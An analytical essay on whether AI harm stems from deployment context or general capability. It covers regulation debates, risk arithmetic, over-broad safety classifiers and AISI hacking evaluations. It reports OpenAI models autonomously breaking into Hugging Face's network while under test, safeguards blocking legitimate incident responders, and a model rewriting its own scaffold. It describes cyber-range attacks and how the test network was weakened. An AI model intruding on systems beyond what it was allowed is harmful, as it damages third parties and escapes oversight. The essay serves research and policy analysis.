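# Does AI harm arise from the context of deployment or from general capability itself?

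## What does it mean to say that harm comes from use and not from capability?

Governments can regulate the companies that train AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, the people and firms that use the models in places like hospitals, banks and courts, or both. Supporters of regulating use usually argue that a capability does no harm by itself, and that harm occurs when someone applies it in a particular setting. In this debate, a capability is what a model can do when someone directs and equips it.

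The premise matters most for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), because the same model can summarise a letter, write software and search a company's network for weaknesses. People who hold the context view think harm depends mainly on the setting in which a model is used, and that officials should judge and govern risk there. People who hold the capability view think some general capabilities are hazardous in themselves and require precautions before any release.

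### The case for regulating use

Matt Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compares AI models to hammers. When someone hurts another person with a hammer, Perault argues, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers see no need for separate rules on making hammers. He says lawmakers treated the internet the same way. They put no obligations on TCP/IP, the protocol that moves data between computers, or on HTTP and SMTP, the protocols beneath websites and email. Developers built on these protocols freely and were held responsible if they broke the law, whatever technology they used.

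Perault concludes that prosecutors should enforce existing fraud, civil rights and consumer protection law against people who use AI to violate it, and should get more technical training if they need it. He thinks rules on AI development would not change those offenders' liability and would mainly burden startups, which cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance as large companies can.

a16z has money at stake in the answer. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists it among the major venture investors in AI. In August 2026 the firm announced a $1.1 billion fund for chips, data centres, robotics and other hardware, as Stanciuc reported in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* (2026). It also helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund that set out to discourage AI regulation. That fund began with more than $100 million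 from a16z, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). An interest of that size is a reason to check the argument closely. It does not make the argument wrong, and people outside the firm have made it too.

Developers who publish their models for anyone to download worry about liability for what strangers do with them. Jeremy Howard, head of the research lab Answer.AI, cited this concern in opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of large models. Howard's *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) compares a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, which are general-purpose tools whose makers cannot ensure that nobody does harm with them. If makers had to answer for every such harm, Howard argues, only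 big businesses with large legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. He wants lawmakers to regulate high-risk applications in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure instead.

Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) recommends, in slightly different terms, that legislators write rules for systems rather than models. A system is a model together with its tools, permissions, instructions, safeguards and operators. The distinction between model and system differs from the one between development and use, because a developer who connects an unreleased model to the internet for a test has assembled a system during development.

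Rishi Sunak's Conservative government made this premise UK policy in its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which has a section headed "Regulating the use – not the technology". Ministers declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. They reasoned that software that spots superficial scratches on machinery can be low-risk even inside critical infrastructure, and that a chatbot that sorts queries for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. They also wanted regulators to consider the benefits lost when AI isn't used where it could help.

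Eleven months later, the UK government qualified this view in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper. The response still held that where and how people use AI determines the level of risk for the large majority of systems, but it conceded that highly capable general-purpose systems challenge a context-based approach. A flaw in one such model can cause harm in many sectors at once, no single regulator's remit covers the model, and the organisations that deploy it may be badly placed to find the flaw. The response therefore made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop such systems.

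### Three claims in one premise

These statements run together a claim about causes, a claim about knowledge and a claim about policy.

The causal claim is that no harm occurs without use. A model stored on a disk, for example, harms nobody if no computer runs it. If running a model for any purpose counts as use, the claim is close to a truism, and rules on use would also cover a developer's own tests. Perault and Howard seem to mean something narrower, since both contrast use with development. In that narrower sense, a single harm during training or testing would refute the claim as a universal rule. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives a mundane possible example: training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright before anyone deploys the model widely.

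The epistemic claim is that nobody can assess risk without knowing the context. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) defends it by comparing two kinds of vehicle. Attentive, experienced drivers take big Ford F-150 trucks down a narrow street at 10 mph, while inexperienced teenagers drive small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous, although the trucks are bigger, heavier and more powerful. The example shows that power alone is a poor guide to risk. But it changes both the vehicle and the driving, so finding out whether the truck's weight matters requires comparing a truck and a Fiat at the same speed, with the same driver.

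Frazier and Reddie mainly criticize laws that use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, to identify risky models. They point out that smaller models sometimes match larger ones. This is a good objection to using compute as a measure of capability, but it leaves open whether capability, properly measured, is a guide to risk. Frazier and Reddie themselves allow that compute thresholds may serve as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

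The regulatory claim is that use is the best place for the law to intervene. In a conversation that a16z published, the firm's Guido Appenzeller made this claim without any theory of harm, arguing that scientists and researchers should be free to innovate and that regulation should begin once a product reaches the market. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode from January 2026, adds that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to go out of date. In that episode, Perault and his two colleagues would hold to the claim only until people better understand AI's marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

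A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. The UK government's 2024 response describes a hypothetical accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool, which another company built on a foreign developer's model. The tool discriminates against applicants because the model was trained on biased employment data. The causal claim holds, since harm occurs only when the firm uses the tool. But the regulatory claim looks weak in this case, because the firm cannot repair the model and it may be difficult to hold anyone else liable under equality law.

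Regulating use can be the better policy even if the claim that harm comes from use is false. Suppose that training a model infringes copyright, so that harm occurs before anyone uses the model. A legislature might still get better results by regulating use if developers evade every rule on training or work from countries that its courts cannot reach.

Product safety standards fit the epistemic claim but contradict the regulatory one. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is advice from two international standards bodies to people who draft such standards. Under the guide, they begin with the context of use, including who is likely to use the product, for what purpose, and what misuse is foreseeable. To reduce the risk, the guide puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Experience has shown that protection built into the design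 tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Perault is right that hammers have no special statute, but safety engineers have not adopted a general preference for controlling use over design.

The causal claim can also be true when the epistemic claim is false. A car with failing brakes hurts nobody in a locked garage, but a mechanic can call it dangerous without knowing who will drive it or where, because it is dangerous on almost any road. The mechanic does assume that someone will drive it, so a weaker version of the epistemic claim is still true: an assessor needs some idea of the range of likely contexts, but doesn't need to know the particular one.

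### Hazard, exposure and risk

Much of the disagreement depends on a few words that everyday speech treats as synonyms. If a model is good at finding security flaws in software, its capability is what it can do when a person gives it a program and the right tools. Its propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. The model might be able to break into a server but almost never try. An affordance is a tool, permission or connection that lets the model act on the world, such as internet access.

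Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. By that definition, the flaw-finding capability is a hazard as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone uses it. But so is a kitchen knife, and ISO/IEC hold that all products include hazards. Proponents of the capability view must therefore also show that the risk is large enough, and arises early enough, to call for precautions before release.

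Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on exposure, on whether an event occurs that can set off the harm, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Exposure means that people, property or the environment are within the hazard's reach. For the flaw-finding model, exposure depends on how many vulnerable machines it can reach, and severity depends on what those machines control.

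The OECD's definition is different. Perset and Aranda define an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction" of AI systems could plausibly lead to an incident. Incidents include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm can therefore come from development or malfunction as well as use, and Perset and Aranda add that hazards may be present at any stage of a system's life. Near misses also count as hazards. A capability alone fits this definition less easily than it fits Guide 51's, because the OECD's definition requires an event or a circumstance. But building a model with that capability under weak containment would surely qualify.

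Context is still part of the assessment. Perset and Aranda say that hazards lie in a system's operating context, among other places. They illustrate risk with a chemical plant, where an explosion poses a greater risk if many people live nearby.

Misuse and misalignment are two different ways that harm can come about. Misuse is harm that a person causes with an AI system, as when a criminal directs the flaw-finding model at a bank. Guide 51 uses the word more broadly, for any use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable behaviour, including a child's. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals that neither its developer nor its user intended. The hammer comparison fits misuse, where there is an attacker to punish, but it offers little guidance on misalignment because hammers have no propensities.

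### Expected harm as a product

Some arithmetic makes clear how capability and context combine. If an analyst can count harm in units, the expected harm from a model is

R(k) = Σ P(c|k) · h(k,c)

Here k is the model's capability and c is a context in which it might operate. P(c|k) is the probability of that context for a model of that capability, and h(k,c) is the harm the model does there. The sign Σ means that P(c|k) is multiplied by h(k,c) for every context and the results are added. This is one way to combine probability with severity, and it counts a 1% chance of losing 100 units the same as a certain loss of 1. Someone who especially fears catastrophes would give large losses extra weight.

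Because the formula multiplies its factors, it can't be used to work out what share of the risk comes from capability and what share from context. Similarly, a rectangle 4 metres long and 3 metres wide has an area of 12 square metres, but no share of that area comes from the length alone, since there would be no area if either side were zero.

In this invented example, a model does no harm in containment. In the open, a weak model does 5 units of harm and a strong one does 100. If each has a 1% chance of being in the open, expected harm is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 for the weak model and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the strong one. Capability could also raise that chance, because a strong model might find gaps in its containment or more people might want to copy or steal it. If the strong model's chance rose to 10%, its expected harm would be 10.

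| Expected harm | 1% chance of being in the open | 10% chance of being in the open |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model (5 units of harm in the open) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Strong model (100 units of harm in the open) | 1 | 10 |

If containment were perfect, every figure in the table would be zero, however strong the model. Otherwise, the strong model is 20 times as harmful as the weak one when both have the same chance of being outside containment.

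The rise from 0.05 to 10 can't be divided into fixed shares for strength and chance, because the shares depend on which is raised first. If the chance is raised first, it adds 0.45 and the greater strength adds the remaining 9.5. If strength is raised first, it adds 0.95 and the greater chance adds 9. The greater chance therefore accounts for about 5% of the rise in the first case and about 90% in the second. The multipliers are the same in either order, 20 for strength and 10 for the chance of being in the open, and experiments can try to measure multipliers of this sort.

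In these terms, the causal claim is that h is zero in every context without use. The epistemic claim, that nobody can work out R from k alone, is correct, although rough bounds on P can be enough to tell a large risk from a small one. The regulatory claim depends on how easily and reliably the law can lower each term, which the formula does not show. The comparisons with hammers and email protocols also rest on an unstated assumption that P does not depend on k, just as making a hammer heavier does not make it more likely to leave the toolbox.

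For AI, that leaves three empirical questions: how far harm varies with context when capability is fixed, how far it varies with capability when context is fixed, and whether capability changes the context, so that a stronger model is more likely to end up where it can do harm.

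## Why do some researchers hold that safety cannot be judged from the model alone?

Frazier and Reddie's example of trucks and Fiats illustrates the epistemic claim that nobody can assess risk without knowing the context, but it doesn't explain why the claim should hold for AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered an explanation in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay on the website now known as AI as Normal Technology. A language model works from the text it is given, but the harm its answer does often depends on facts outside that text, such as who is asking and what they will do next. Narayanan and Kapoor, who write mainly about misuse, conclude that safety questions, with a few exceptions, are meaningless without a specified context.

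### The phishing argument

Phishing emails trick people into opening a link or attachment that steals from them or infects their computers. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive ones, tailored to a particular person from public information. Developers can't easily train a model to refuse such requests, because a typical phishing email is a note about an urgent project deadline with a link or attachment, and honest colleagues send each other notes like that every day. The malicious part is the linked page or attached file, which the fraudster doesn't need to show the model.

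A manager and a fraudster can send the model the same request for an email. The model has no way to distinguish them from the text, so it can avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Better training would not change this. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, but that would not stop a fraudster who asks for an ordinary email, because the request breaks no rule.

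Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about the widespread fear that chatbots would tell terrorists how to make pathogens. They reply that this information is already on the internet and that the hard steps come later, when the terrorist has to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or getting infected, and spread the weapon. They accept that a model could help with those steps, as it can with almost any knowledge work. But most of the terrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so to ensure it never helped, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

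Disinformation is even harder to block, because it need not be false. Even if a developer built a model that never wrote a false sentence, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading content contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false content did.

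Narayanan and Kapoor admit some exceptions. Sexual images of children are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to produce them without knowing the context, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it important that developers train models to do so. Text that a model has memorised from copyrighted works is another exception. They originally included intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. Developers can only block all intimate images, as many do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this worthwhile, since it restricts honest users far less than a ban on emails would.

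If models can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the harm has to be prevented some other way. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Defences against phishing include email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review accounts afterwards. An investigator may have hundreds of queries from one account, and perhaps a disinformation campaign that has already appeared online, which is much more information than a model has when it answers a single query.

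Narayanan and Kapoor still support red teaming, in which testers try to make models do harm, but mainly to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to do it because developers have a reason to avoid finding dangers in their own models. A developer that builds the best possible hacking operation around its model may discover a danger it can't remove, and would then have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

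Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model impose a burden. Because any photograph might now be AI-generated, everyone, including people who never use AI, has to change how they judge images. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that burden, but they see no legal tool that would make developers do so.

### Refusing too much and too little

A filter that can't see the context turns away some honest people whose requests look dangerous and lets through some dishonest people whose requests look ordinary. Developers can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other, and the best balance depends on the stakes.

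Suppose one in 1,000 people who send a certain request means harm, and an answer is worth 1 unit to each of the others. Answering all 1,000 produces 999 units of benefit, so it is worthwhile unless the answer to the malicious sender does more than 999 units of harm. Helping with ordinary emails may well be worthwhile by this measure, but helping with a virus may not be, even if only one sender in a million is malicious, because an epidemic could do more than a million units of harm.

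Anthropic faced this choice when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It used classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests, to send most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave much the same reason as Narayanan and Kapoor: a query that is useful to a professional can be dangerous when it comes from someone malicious. Anthropic also admitted that the safeguards were too broad, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

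Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) gives examples of how closely good and harmful biology can resemble each other. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Sophisticated attackers know about this overlap and can present dangerous work as ordinary research.

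By then Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

So missing context explains only part of the over-blocking in June. A question about a blood test usually looks harmless from its text alone, so a more precise classifier could let it through. The phishing argument applies to the remaining requests, which may look the same whether they come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gave no figure for those it misses, so the 85% covers only over-blocking.

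For those remaining requests, Anthropic now relies on information from outside the conversation. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a verification programme that gives vetted life scientists access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for their work. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology research, and its applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and show that the research fits their institution's mission. A question about a virus would rarely include this information, and the model could not check it if it did.

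In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to its network by an autonomous AI system. (OpenAI later disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which it was testing at the time.) According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack using leading commercial models over the internet. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face explained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

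Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that this attracted even more attention than the break-in.

A fraudster hides the malicious page from the model, whereas Hugging Face showed the models everything. The more evidence of the attack it supplied, the more its request looked like an attack, because the safeguards had no proof of who was submitting the log. Giving filters more to read would therefore help in some cases but not others. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Fable 5 already check files, web pages and stored memory as well as the user's message. That might expose a fraudster who carelessly uploaded the malicious attachment, but it would not have helped Hugging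 Face.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It did not conclude that providers should remove their safeguards.

### Assessing a part without the whole

Safety engineers reached a similar position long before chatbots. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the traditional approach as downstream safety, which assesses a product in the conditions where it will operate. Upstream safety instead assesses a general model's capabilities, largely without reference to any application.

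Some researchers give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply and check its control software with special care. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Even an engineer who knew everything about the robot could not choose between these precautions without knowing where it would be used.

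Some standards do let engineers analyse a component by itself. The car industry calls such a component a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on the analysis of one, a flat electric motor for vehicles. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. The engineers had to consider every possible layout, which was more complex than analysing one actual design. This was difficult but evidently possible, though a language model has many more possible uses than a motor.

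McDermid and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Google DeepMind's safety framework, which lists capabilities that may call for extra precautions. One is the ability to acquire resources and run additional copies of itself. They point out that a model might use this ability to search for signs of cancer or to draw cats, so on the downstream view, nobody can assess the risk except in an application. This example is less convincing than the motor example. An engineer doesn't approve a motor because one layout is safe, and a harmless use of self-copying is little help in judging the harmful ones.

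McDermid and colleagues still see a role for upstream work, and they propose a combined safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. One part of the combined case would cover the general-purpose model and draw on tests and red teaming. Other parts would cover the version adapted to the task and the system around it.

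These researchers worry that when one AI system is used to guard another, both may fail in the same way at the same time if they share an underlying model or training data. Someone who assesses such an arrangement in a hospital therefore needs to know about the model as well as the hospital.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), a paper by lawyers and computer scientists, raises a related objection to testing models. When a tool has a single job, such as screening tenants, an evaluator knows what it is supposed to predict and what inputs to expect, and another evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no set job, so evaluators instead measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that bear little resemblance to what people do with the model. The results can also change a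 great deal with the wording of a prompt or with later training.

Even a perfect test of the model would leave out its users, the organisation that deploys it and that organisation's rules. Wang and colleagues call this omission the "framing trap", a term from Selbst and others. They make the same criticism of SB 1047, the California bill that Howard opposed, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They argue that such an assessment can misidentify where and how harm arises.

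This objection is stronger for some harms than for others. A recruitment tool's effect on applicants depends heavily on who applies, what the job is and how the employer uses the scores, so testing the model alone reveals little. A model's ability to give a trained biologist working instructions for a dangerous virus depends much less on where the biologist works.

Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, if rules on use are impractical and the benefits outweigh the harms. They also require the risk to be severe, plausible and "attributable to the existence and configuration of the technology". Examining the technology should reveal at least part of such a risk.

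### Safety measures inside the model

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with a number of their points but objected to their blanket conclusion. He argued that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model. At other times, he thought, it is better to intervene in the surrounding system or the setting, and choosing where to intervene takes skill.

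This reply addresses where to act, but not what an assessor can know. The two sides are closer on where to act than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse some requests and say that red teaming and training have some use.

Researchers differ most over models that anyone can download. When a developer hosts a model, it can check requests, keep records and suspend accounts. Someone who downloads the model can run it without supervision. *Deep Ignorance*, a post from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, notes that refusals and input filters can plausibly work only where users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors. Email scanners still work against the output of a downloaded model, but other harms may have no equally good defence downstream.

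EleutherAI and its collaborators propose removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), argues that the problem is urgent because the capabilities of downloadable models tend to lag only six to twelve months behind those of closed ones.

Filtering the training data withholds the same knowledge from everyone, so nobody has to judge who is asking. It works poorly against phishing, because it would have to remove the model's ability to write emails. It suits knowledge that could do enormous damage and that few honest people need, though even then some vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), a position paper, recommends combining controls on training data with changes to the trained model and guardrails on the finished system, because each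 fails in characteristic ways when used alone. It lists knowledge with both good and harmful uses as an unsolved problem.

### The same request to a stronger model

In the phishing argument, a manager and a fraudster send identical requests to the same model and get identical emails. Finding out whether the model matters requires comparing two models given the same request by the same person, as with the truck and the Fiat.

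Fable 5's safeguards depend on comparing how dangerous two models would be in the same hands. When a classifier flags a biology question, Anthropic usually can't tell whether the sender is a vaccine researcher or a weapons maker. It passes the question to Opus anyway, because Opus would give a malicious sender less help. If the two models were equally dangerous, switching would not reduce the risk.

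An example with invented numbers shows why it can make sense for a strong model to refuse a question that a weak model answers. A million people send the same question, and one of them is malicious. The strong model's answer gives each honest sender 1 unit of benefit but lets the malicious one do 10 million units of expected harm. The weak model's answer gives each honest sender 0.8 units of benefit and leads to 100,000 units of expected harm. Answering everyone produces a net loss of about 9 million units with the strong model and a net gain of about 700,000 with the weak one, which is also better than refusing everyone. The developer knows equally little about the senders in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the models.

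Anthropic has published some evidence that the gap between real models is large. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models, although nobody had trained them for the task. In August, Anthropic added that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities that were unavailable elsewhere. A company's claims about the power of its own product deserve some suspicion, but Anthropic acted on these claims even though this hurt its biology customers.

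The biology example now looks partly out of date. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that a chatbot mostly repeated what was already on the internet. That no longer describes the best models, although an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. Their other point, that a terrorist's questions would look much like a scientist's, has held up well, and Anthropic now makes it too.

A stronger model probably adds little to any one phishing email, because plenty of fraudsters can write a plausible one without help. It could add much more to a whole attack. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attack in which a model scans social media profiles, writes the phishing email, takes over an account, steals the data and hides the traces. They want red teams to warn defenders early when models become able to do all this, so that defenders can prepare. Red teams can give that warning before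 anyone knows who the attackers will be.

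## Is a capability a property of the model or of its surroundings?

Red teams give a model a task, some tools and a limit on how long it can run, and changing any of these can change the result. This seems to support the view that harm arises from context. If what a model can do depends on its equipment, then perhaps capability belongs to the whole system, and it makes little sense to call a model dangerous before anyone has built a system around it.

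### How testers measure a capability

A language model takes in text and produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. Researchers call a model that works in this loop an agent. Testers also set a budget, usually in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. More tokens let an agent reason for longer, fix its mistakes or start again. Testers also put some effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance, for example by rewording the instructions.

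A capability score means little without the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model gets and how many tokens it can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures specific skills with narrow hacking tasks. For one comparison, it used 70 of these tasks and allowed five attempts at each, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Under those conditions, GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that Hugging Face used to investigate a break-in to its systems, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier.

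A test gives a lower bound on a model's capability. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, at least with the equipment it had, but a model that fails might have succeeded with another attempt, a better tool or clearer instructions.

Anthropic found a good example while studying AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Cryptographers often practise on weakened versions of AES that scramble the data fewer times. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, to improve on the best known attacks. At first the model would not work on the problem, and wrote that even the weakened versions were "just genuinely hard".

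The researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and so don't try. Mythos Preview then rewrote its own scaffold to tell itself to look for new ideas. After a few more short messages and about a billion tokens of output, it had sped up the best attack on a version of the cipher with seven of the usual ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still far too slow to use, and it does not work on the full cipher. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure, although the model was the same throughout.

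Tests can also be too easy to reveal a model's limits. The longest of AISI's narrow tasks would take a person 12 hours, and AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on these almost every time. The results therefore can't show how much harder a task must be before these models begin to fail.

### Different models on the same network

Testers can find out how much the model matters by changing it while keeping its surroundings fixed. AISI did this with Zero Energy, the hardest of its simulated company networks. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its network (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had planted a way into its earlier networks but not into this one.

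Each model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login for the company's Windows accounts. The model received no guidance beyond its goal, which was to take control of the research division's Windows machines by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs it completed and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

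GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 independent runs in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Still, luck is a poor explanation for the gap between succeeding in every run and succeeding in none. All three models had the same network and goal, so most of the difference must come from the models.

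The gap looks smaller on tests that cover a wider range of difficulty. The security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Zero Energy happened to be too hard for one model but not for the other two, so a difference of degree showed up as the difference between failure and success.

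*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main ways AISI made the attack easier, some of them by accident. The models' safeguards were off. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

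These conditions don't explain why two models succeeded and a third failed on the same network, but they matter for predicting what would happen to a real company. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that testers include active defenders, partly because models may soon beat every test without them. On the other hand, AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could each improve the results. So the test gives a lower bound on what these models can do to a network like Zero Energy, but not to a better defended one.

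### The same model with a bigger budget

Testers can also keep the model fixed and change the resources it can use. An earlier AISI study with Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the token budget step by step and recorded how performance changed. About 8% of the narrow hacking tasks required at least 10 million tokens, and some required as many as 50 million.

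AISI summarises such results as a time horizon. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that would take a skilled person two hours. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about two hours to about 14. The longest narrow task AISI had described takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably extrapolated from a fitted curve, and it is less certain than the increase itself.

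Low budgets hide the hardest tasks first. Across hacking and software engineering tasks, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly as a power of the time a person would need:

tokens ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

If a task takes a person twice as long, the agent needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. With a fixed budget, an agent gets a full attempt at short tasks but runs out of tokens partway through long ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million would have ended that run after about 3% of the work, and AISI might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

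A bigger token budget made the time horizon seven times longer without any change to the model, which a supporter of the context view could fairly cite. But the size of the gain also depends on the model. AISI found that newer models get more out of extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Extra tokens don't help with everything. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack.

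An earlier AISI network, The Last Ones, shows that neither a good model nor a large token budget is enough by itself. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. No model could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens, but a large budget had not been enough for earlier models. According to AISI, Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in three of its ten attempts.

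Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, takes a position close to the context view in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It says the real unit of cyber risk is increasingly the full system, which includes the model, its scaffold, its tools and its autonomy. The firm has a commercial interest in alarm about hacking, but AISI's budget experiments support it on this point.

But that conclusion does not justify waiting until someone deploys the model. Booz Allen itself infers that tests of the model alone understate the risk. People can add better tools after release, and AISI expects capabilities that are too expensive to use today to become affordable as tokens get cheaper. What a model can do for $1,000 may therefore grow long after its developer finishes testing it. This is a problem for any law or voluntary pledge that sets limits by capability.

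### Fragile glasses and changed locks

Philosophers use the word disposition for a property that shows only in certain circumstances. A wine glass sitting in a cupboard is fragile because of its structure, although the fragility shows only when something strikes the glass. If someone packs the glass in foam, it may survive a fall, but the glass itself is as fragile as before.

Similarly, a model can't break into anything without a scaffold, and one that refuses every hacking request may never do so. Either model still has the capability if it would succeed once someone supplied the scaffold or got around the refusals. AISI switched off the Astra models' safeguards for much the same reason an engineer would unpack a glass before testing its strength.

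Fragility also comes in degrees. Earthquake engineers draw a fragility curve for a building, which gives the chance of damage at each strength of shaking. The shaking comes from the ground, but the curve describes the building, and two buildings on the same street can have very different curves. AISI treats capability as a curve too, with the token budget in place of the shaking. In symbols, a tester estimates

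p = f(m, t, a, b, e)

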